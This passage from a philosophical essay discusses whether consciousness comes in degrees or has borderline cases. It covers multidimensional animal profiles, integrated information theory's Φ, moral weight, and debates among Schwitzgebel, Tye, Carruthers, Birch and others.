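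Bayne and Carter (2018), in *Dimensions of consciousness and the psychedelic state*, apply the same reasoning to psychedelics. They argue that these drugs affect different aspects of consciousness in fundamentally different ways, so it is wrong to call the result a "higher" state. If a drug made colours more vivid but conversations harder to follow, an overall score would hide both changes.

The main weakness of the approach is that there is no agreed rule for choosing the dimensions, and the choice affects which states can be compared. Suppose scores on different dimensions were independent and there were no ties. With two dimensions, half of all pairs of states would have a clear ranking, because one state would score higher on both. With five dimensions, only 1 pair in 16 would, and with ten, only 1 in 512. Real dimensions are probably correlated, which would make clear rankings more common.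 But a theorist who kept adding dimensions could make almost any two states impossible to compare.

### Profiles of animals

In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) extend the idea to other species. They think it "barely makes sense" to ask whether a human is more conscious than an octopus. They propose giving each species a profile with five dimensions instead of a level.

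| Dimension | What varies | One way to study it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | How finely an animal consciously perceives things, separately for each sense | Whether it can link two stimuli separated by a short gap |
| Evaluative richness | How finely it registers things as good or bad | Whether it trades one need against another |
| Unity | How integrated its experience is at one time | Whether something learned with one eye is available to the other |
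| Temporality | How integrated its experience is over time | Whether it remembers particular events and plans for new ones |
| Selfhood | How far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world | Whether it recognises a mark on its body in a mirror |

Species can rank differently on different dimensions of consciousness, and even within a single dimension. Elephants probably have richer experiences of smell than humans do, but less detailed visual experiences. Vision also has several components, including how much an animal takes in at once and how small a difference it can detect, so it may be impossible to rank two species overall even on vision.

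In this framework, integration covers two of the five dimensions. More of it makes an animal's experience more unified or more continuous, but doesn't make the animal more conscious overall. The evidence on unity is also mixed within a single animal. Pigeons can usually transfer what they learn from one eye to the other through the parts of the visual field that guide pecking, but nearly all fail to do so through the upper and side parts. Birch and colleagues conjecture from anatomy that mammals have the most unified experience, followed by birds and then cephalopods such as octopuses.

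However, a low score for unity could mean that the bird is one subject whose experiences are only loosely connected, or that it is two subjects, each with a completely unified experience. In the second case, the score would describe the bird as a whole but neither subject. Anyone using the framework would need to determine how many subjects there are before measuring how unified each one is.

The tests may also measure some abilities that don't require consciousness. Rats will put up with a colder chamber to reach a sweeter drink, which suggests that they weigh cold and sweetness on a common scale. Birch and colleagues note that researchers often link combining senses in this way to consciousness, but that it may not strictly require consciousness. So we can use a profile to infer how an animal's experience varies only if we have other reasons to think that the animal has experience.

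Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion from workspace theory in *The Negative Semantic Argument*. Other animals may have something like a workspace, but the systems that receive its broadcasts resemble human ones only in some respects. Other species would then differ from us along many dimensions, even if ignition in humans is all-or-nothing.

### Φ as one quantity among several

The 2026 review *Integrated information theory* argues that supporters of the theory can adopt a multidimensional approach too. It proposes three quantities from the theory's own causal structures. The average of Φ over a period would represent the average intensity of consciousness. The variation of quantities within the structure over the same period would show how much the contents were changing. The structure's complexity, meaning how uneven its pattern of connections was, would represent the complexity of the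 experience.

An inactive grid would have a high average Φ but the lowest possible variation and complexity, which is why the review describes its consciousness as minimal. But by the reasoning that applies to the dream and the light sedation, a large grid would not be less conscious overall than a person. It would have a higher average Φ but lower variation and complexity, so it might not be possible to rank the two. Calling the grid's consciousness minimal requires giving more weight to variation and complexity than to Φ, and the review doesn't derive those weights from the theory.

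It is also unclear whether average Φ should be called "intensity". Attending a rock concert is more intense, in the ordinary sense, than looking at a blank wall, but Φ might be just as high in someone looking at the wall. The review accepts that it is "not well-defined what aspect of phenomenology Φ itself captures", which is close to Pautz's complaint. All three quantities also depend on calculations that the theory can't yet define for a real brain.

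The review also notes that human consciousness includes a sense of self, awareness of our own thoughts, and the capacity to suffer, and that it is hard to see how any quantity derived from the causal structure would measure these. Birch and colleagues can add such dimensions to their profiles, but a theory that claims to derive every feature of experience from causal structure has to derive these too.

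### From degree to moral weight

Even if some creatures are more conscious than others, their interests may not matter more. Being conscious at all may be enough to make a creature matter, but how much it matters is a separate question. In a 2017 report, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy examined consciousness as one common criterion for being a moral patient, a being that matters for its own sake. It noted that anyone deciding how much to value work on chicken or fish welfare would also need a view on other criteria.

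The argument from degrees of consciousness to moral weight needs the extra premise that, other things being equal, a harm matters more when the victim is more conscious. Many people would reject this premise for humans. If a few drinks halved a person's Φ, that would not make breaking their arm half as bad. The alcohol might make the injury hurt less, but then the harm would be smaller because there was less pain, not because the person was less conscious.

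A defender could instead claim that creatures with a higher Φ can suffer more intensely, but that claim needs its own evidence. A vast grid that experienced only empty space would have an enormous Φ and nothing to suffer from, while a small animal in agony might have a much lower Φ. If moral weight followed Φ, we would have more reason to protect the grid than the animal.

Multidimensional profiles require a similar premise about which dimensions matter morally. Evaluative richness seems more relevant than sharp eyesight, but an animal with more of it does not always suffer more. Such an animal may notice small discomforts that another would miss, while one that makes only crude distinctions between good and bad might feel nothing between contentment and agony, and its agony could be as bad as ours.

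## Whether weak integration makes consciousness borderline

Even if some creatures are more conscious than others, there may not always be a fact about whether a creature is conscious at all. In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel compares being conscious with having money. One person can have far more money than another, but there is a sharp line between having none and having a single cent. By contrast, a bus is no more a vehicle than a bicycle is, but there may be no fact about whether a motor home without its wheels, or a piece of cardboard that a child uses as a sled, is a vehicle.

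| | Has borderline cases | Has no borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| Comes in degrees | Being bald | Having money |
| Doesn't come in degrees | Being a vehicle | Being exactly equal to four |

A weakly integrated creature could therefore be slightly but definitely conscious, like someone with one cent, or it could be a borderline case.

### The argument from gradual change

Brains evolved in small steps, and each brain develops in small steps from a fertilised egg. Schwitzgebel argues that this leaves four options:

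1. Nothing is conscious.
2. Everything is conscious.
3. A sharp line separates conscious systems from the rest.
4. Some systems are borderline cases.

The first two don't avoid the problem as easily as they seem to. Someone who thinks every electron is conscious must still say which combinations of particles are conscious. Unless every combination is, however scattered, the boundary between those that are and those that aren't is either sharp or vague. Someone who denies that consciousness exists will still want a word for whatever distinguishes a waking person from a stone, and can ask whether the boundary of that is sharp or vague.

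Schwitzgebel prefers the fourth option because most scientific theories base consciousness on something that varies gradually. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for example, compares consciousness to fame, in that a content is conscious if enough other brain processes can use it. But this idea doesn't determine how many processes are enough, which ones count or how long they must be able to use the content. On other theories, a conscious animal must be able to learn flexibly, or to link two events separated in time. It would be surprising if remembering the first event for 0.50 seconds made an animal conscious and remembering it for 0.49 seconds did not.

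Some philosophers think that even "bald" has an exact cut-off that nobody can discover, so there is always a fact about whether someone is bald. Schwitzgebel suggests that they ask instead whether "conscious" is more like "green" or more like a term with a sharp boundary in nature, such as "in the lowest energy level" when applied to an electron.

### A sudden or a tiny beginning

A defender of a sharp line could compare the start of consciousness to water freezing. Water cools without changing much and then turns to ice, and perhaps one more neural connection could similarly make an unconscious brain conscious. Schwitzgebel replies that when water freezes, many of its properties change together. If consciousness always began this way, memory, attention and the ability to report should also change suddenly and together. They often do when someone wakes up, but people also dream, and different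 abilities can return at different times after an anaesthetic. If consciousness instead switches on while almost nothing else changes, it would make hardly any difference to what the brain does, and behaviour and brain recordings would be poor evidence for it.

This argument is compatible with the evidence for ignition, because Schwitzgebel accepts that sudden transitions may be typical. He claims only that in-between cases are possible. Even water takes time to freeze, and anyone who rules out a single millisecond of borderline consciousness needs a sharper boundary than ordinary brain processes provide. His conclusion is therefore modest, since it allows that borderline states might be rare and very short.

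Consciousness might instead begin with the smallest possible amount, which Schwitzgebel calls a "luminous penny". He asks us to imagine our visual field shrinking to a grey dot, which then disappears. It is hard to find an animal whose experience would be that simple. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees anything consciously, it presumably sees more than a dot. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails, and eventually to systems as simple as a thermostat. But this assumes that an animal's conscious vision is roughly as rich as its visual abilities. Human brains process a good deal that people don't experience, so a lizard's brain might too.

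The choice also matters for Cerullo's argument about replacing a person's neurons one by one with machines. He argues that if the machines could not support consciousness, the person's experience would have to fade or to vanish with one particular neuron. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) answers a similar argument by assuming that consciousness is vague at its boundaries and that conscious brain activity has a holistic structure. He acknowledges that both assumptions are controversial. If consciousness is vague at its boundaries, there need not be a particular neuron whose replacement ends the person's experience.

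### A line at zero

Under integrated information theory, even a tiny amount of consciousness is definitely consciousness. A graded quantity can still have a sharp boundary at zero. Temperature, for example, varies smoothly, but an object is either warmer than absolute zero or it isn't.

Suppose unit B always copies unit A, but A copies B correctly only some of the time. If A copies correctly 51% of the time, the formula in version 4.0 gives a φs of about 0.015 ibits. At 50.1%, φs is about 0.0014 ibits, and at 50%, where A's state is random, it is zero. If no overlapping set has a higher φs, then under the theory the pair is conscious at 50.1% and not at 50%, with no borderline case between them.

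*Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (Godfrey-Smith, 2021) quotes Koch as writing that any integrated information above zero in such a system brings "a corresponding tiny amount of experience". This follows from identifying experience with integrated information. A higher threshold would need a separate justification, as would a claim that only objects heavier than a gram have mass.

The theory implies that very simple things can be conscious. Tononi accepts this and replies, as he did about the grid, that common sense is a poor guide. But the theory doesn't imply that everything is conscious, since exclusion rules out crowds of people and the 2025 revision rules out perfectly predictable systems.

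These limits make the theory less extravagant than the view that everything is conscious, but they aren't evidence that a noisy pair of units has experience. Exclusion also reintroduces sudden beginnings and endings, because slightly weakening a link can turn one subject into two. Schwitzgebel's objection to sudden transitions therefore applies, since a tiny physical change can make a large difference to who is conscious.

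The sharp line also requires an exact value of φs, which version 4.0 doesn't provide for systems with memory. But this gap in the theory is no reason to think that such systems are borderline cases.

### How much broadcast is enough

Workspace theory offers no equally natural place to draw the line, because it doesn't specify how widely information must be broadcast. Schwitzgebel notes that even jellyfish and snails use nerve signals to coordinate whole-body movements, and that this might or might not count as a very simple workspace.

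Ignition makes the problem less noticeable in humans, because a content usually either spreads widely or stays local. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel points out that engineers could build artificial systems that make each piece of information available to some processes but not others, so there might be "half-ignitions" with no clear answer about consciousness.

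| Theory | What a conscious system or content needs | Likely boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | A φs above zero and above that of every overlapping set | Sharp, with slight consciousness in very simple systems |
| Global workspace theory | Broadcast to enough processes | Vague, unless ignition is always all-or-nothing |
| Recurrent processing theory | Enough feedback between sensory areas | Vague |
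| Theories based on learning | Learning that is flexible enough | Vague |

If we knew that workspace theory was true, borderline consciousness would be much less mysterious. Schwitzgebel imagines knowing that a workspace of one size was definitely conscious and a somewhat smaller one definitely wasn't. Researchers could then study workspaces of intermediate size and learn what they can do.

### Imagining a borderline state

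Many philosophers think borderline consciousness is inconceivable. We can imagine that a snail feels something, or that it feels nothing, but when we try to imagine it half-feeling something, we imagine a faint feeling, which is still a feeling. Schwitzgebel himself once had this difficulty. In *One reason I'm worried about my concept* (2009), he wrote that he could picture someone gradually going bald, or a bottle hanging half out of a backpack, but couldn't get his "head around this vagueness" in the case of experience.

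He now thinks the demand is unreasonable. Imagining a state from the inside means imagining what it is like, but there is nothing that a borderline state is definitely like. Asking to be shown what it is like is the same mistake as accepting a shade as borderline green only if it matches a sample of definite green. He also compares the demand to a pupil's complaint that nobody can picture 3*i* sheep, where *i* is the square root of −1. The complaint is true, but it doesn't show anything wrong with imaginary numbers.

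Reviewing Michael Tye's 2021 book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, David Papineau offers a related explanation. According to Thomas Nagel, we imagine an experience from the inside by putting ourselves in a state that resembles it. If so, trying to imagine a borderline state would at best produce another borderline state. Papineau sees no similar difficulty in thinking about such a state from the outside, for example by describing what the brain is doing.

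These replies explain why we would fail to imagine borderline consciousness even if it existed. They don't show that it exists, because we would fail to imagine an impossible state too. The case for its existence therefore has to come from the argument about gradual change.

Experiments are unlikely to help much either. Schwitzgebel suggests using masked images, which people usually see if they last 200 milliseconds and usually miss if they last 30. People might be borderline conscious of some images shown for an intermediate time. But when a volunteer reports a "brief glimpse", they are reporting an experience, however faint. When they can't say whether they saw anything, there may be a definite answer that they don't know. Neither report lets us tell a borderline state from a definitely conscious or unconscious one.

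### Arguments that consciousness is sharp

Michael Antony develops the objection in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?*. He argues that anyone who fully understands a vague concept can imagine a series of cases that changes gradually from one side to the other. For baldness, the series consists of people with fewer and fewer hairs. But Antony can find no equivalent of the number of hairs for consciousness. Having a point of view doesn't qualify, because it already implies being conscious. The number of connections in a workspace doesn't qualify either, because people can understand what consciousness is without accepting workspace theory.

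Schwitzgebel replies that our concept of consciousness may be incomplete. In 1500, people might have thought that metals could shade gradually from lead into gold, and that a sharp boundary separated living from non-living things. They would have been wrong about both, even though they knew the words well enough to talk about gold and living things.

The disagreement also matters for theories of consciousness. In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), Antony argues that if the concept of a conscious state is both sharp and correct, then common theories that tie consciousness to complex physical or functional properties are false. A supporter of such a theory can accept that the concept is sharp but deny that it is correct.

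Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, gives a different argument for sharpness. He accepts that experience can be more or less intense, as a light can be brighter or dimmer, but holds that if there is any light at all, the light is on. His argument has two main premises:

- For any borderline case, there is a description that would show a sufficiently competent speaker why it is borderline. Learning that a man is 5 feet 10 inches tall, for example, can show why he is a borderline case of "tall".
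- We can conceive of zombies, which are physically just like conscious creatures but have no experience.

Suppose a biologist gives a complete physical description of a snail. If we can conceive of a zombie snail that fits the description and definitely has no experience, the description doesn't show that the real snail is borderline conscious. Simon argues that no other kind of description can show borderline consciousness either. For instance, a description of someone slowly falling asleep is compatible with their experience stopping at an exact moment.

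The first premise is doubtful for things we don't yet understand. An eighteenth-century doctor given a complete chemical description of a virus would not have been able to tell that viruses are borderline cases of life. Simon could answer that the doctor was not competent enough with the word "alive". But perhaps nobody is yet competent enough with "conscious", in which case our failure to find a suitable description is weak evidence about consciousness.

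Tye is persuaded that consciousness should have borderline cases if it is a complex physical property, but also that such cases are inconceivable. He proposes that every basic particle has a simple property, consciousness*, with no content of its own. A larger system inherits this property only when its particles form a representation that is "poised" to guide action and thought. This happens in people but not in rocks, just as elegant acts sometimes, but not always, make up an elegant play.

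Papineau objects that it can be vague whether a representation is poised, and Tye admits this. If there is still a sharp point at which consciousness* passes to the whole, that point seems just as arbitrary as the one Tye wanted to avoid. Schwitzgebel instead reads Tye as allowing that it can be indeterminate whether an animal is conscious, even though consciousness* itself is sharp. That reading avoids the arbitrary line, but only by accepting that animals can be borderline conscious.

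Papineau also suggests that our belief in a sharp boundary may be left over from thinking of consciousness as non-physical. Many nineteenth-century thinkers believed that living things had a vital force, which each thing either had or lacked. Once biologists gave up that idea, they could accept viruses as borderline cases of life. Tye replies that a similar change in how we think of consciousness would mean nobody had ever been conscious, which is absurd. But biologists gave up the vital force without concluding that nobody had ever been alive.

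### The gradual evolution of experience

Godfrey-Smith uses the same comparison with life to explain how experience could have evolved gradually. Life involves several capacities, including metabolism and reproduction, and a virus has only some of them. He thinks experience may also depend on a cluster of features that evolved at different times. People definitely have experience and armchairs definitely don't, but some organisms may have only part of the cluster.

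He traces one possible history. Even single cells sense their surroundings and respond in ways that help them survive. Hydra, a small relative of jellyfish, has four separate networks of neurons with different jobs, while swimming jellyfish seem to coordinate their behaviour more closely. In animals with a left and a right side, the nervous system became more integrated still. Even a roundworm with about 300 neurons uses some of them to account for how its own movements affect its senses, so it can respond differently to changes it causes and changes that happen around it. In many such animals, large patterns of brain activity help organise behaviour, and several senses can alter them at once.

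On this account, integration matters because it gives an animal a single point of view from which it senses and acts. This differs from integrated information theory, in which a grid of logic gates could be conscious without sensing or doing anything. Godfrey-Smith thinks that a point of view can become more or less definite as the abilities to sense and act develop. He rejects Bayne, Hohwy and Owen's claim that having a point of view is like being a member of the United Nations, which a country either is or isn't.

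He doesn't conclude that bacteria and plants are conscious, just as someone who says height comes in degrees doesn't conclude that more people are tall. He also doesn't give each organism a score, such as 0.2 or 0.6, because an organism can have some features of experience and lack others without having a place on a single scale.

The account shows how the ingredients of experience could have developed gradually, but a critic could accept this and still think experience itself began suddenly. Godfrey-Smith finds it hard not to see an animal with all these ingredients as something like an experiencing being, though he admits that such intuitions are weak evidence on their own. The early stages are also hard to study because no living animal has half a nervous system.

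He also considers an alternative history in which experience evolved before close integration, since many complex animals process their senses quite separately. In that history, a weakly integrated animal could be definitely conscious, rather than a borderline case, but have several loosely connected experiences instead of one unified experience.

### Animals that resemble us only partly

Carruthers accepts that workspaces vary gradually between species, but in *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* he concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are conscious. He thinks each of us understands phenomenal consciousness from our own case, and nothing in that understanding settles how similar to ours an animal's workspace must be for the animal to be conscious, so we would have to choose the boundary ourselves. In the comments below the post, he extends this conclusion to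 human infants, young children and some adults with brain damage.

This goes much further than Schwitzgebel's view, on which dogs and apes can be definitely conscious while some simpler animals are borderline. In a comment on *5. The Positive Semantic Argument*, Carruthers says that the problem is perhaps "a sort of indeterminacy" and that he doesn't regard it as vagueness. He also thinks that it doesn't matter, because if we knew everything about how a monkey perceives, learns and decides, there would be nothing left to find out about its mind. According to Simon's review of Carruthers' 2019 book *Human and Animal Minds*, Carruthers also believes that consciousness is not what matters morally.

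Birch (2020), in *Global Workspace Theory and Animal Consciousness*, accuses Carruthers of a double standard. Our ordinary concept of consciousness suggests both that it doesn't come in degrees and that there is always a fact about whether a creature has it. Carruthers treats the first idea as immune to future science but gives up the second. Birch thinks scientists are more likely to make us reconsider the first than the second.

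Birch also argues that consciousness may depend on a core broadcasting mechanism that humans share with many other animals. If so, there could be a definite answer to whether those animals are conscious, even if they lack our ability to speak or reflect. The experiments in which prefrontal neurons ignited when monkeys reported a faint dot make this a reasonable possibility, at least for monkeys, but they don't establish that consciousness depends on ignition.

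*The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy* objects that Carruthers' argument would also eliminate facts about human consciousness. If I understand consciousness only from my own case, and other people's brains differ somewhat from mine, I need a reason to think those differences don't matter. Carruthers can reply that ignition works much the same way in all healthy adults, but he then has to explain why that similarity settles the question for other people when a similar mechanism in a monkey would not settle it for the monkey.

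Birch (2022) later found another possible source of indeterminacy. Many philosophers think that consciousness is a physical property even though we can't show this just by reflecting on our concepts. Birch argues that, if they are right, it is hard to avoid concluding that "consciousness" has no definite reference. The word could refer to a property of neurons that is distinctive to mammals, or to a more general functional property that many other animals share.

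Papineau, as Schwitzgebel quotes him, compares this kind of indeterminacy to a word for whale oil after traders introduce a petroleum product that looks and works the same. If nobody has decided whether the word refers to what the oil is made of or what it does, there may be no fact about whether it covers the new product. Schwitzgebel doubts that "consciousness" is indeterminate in this way, because he thinks clear examples, such as pains and visual sensations, share one obvious property. But if Birch is right, an octopus might have the functional property without the one distinctive to mammals. Whether it was conscious would then be indeterminate, no matter how strongly integrated its nervous system was.
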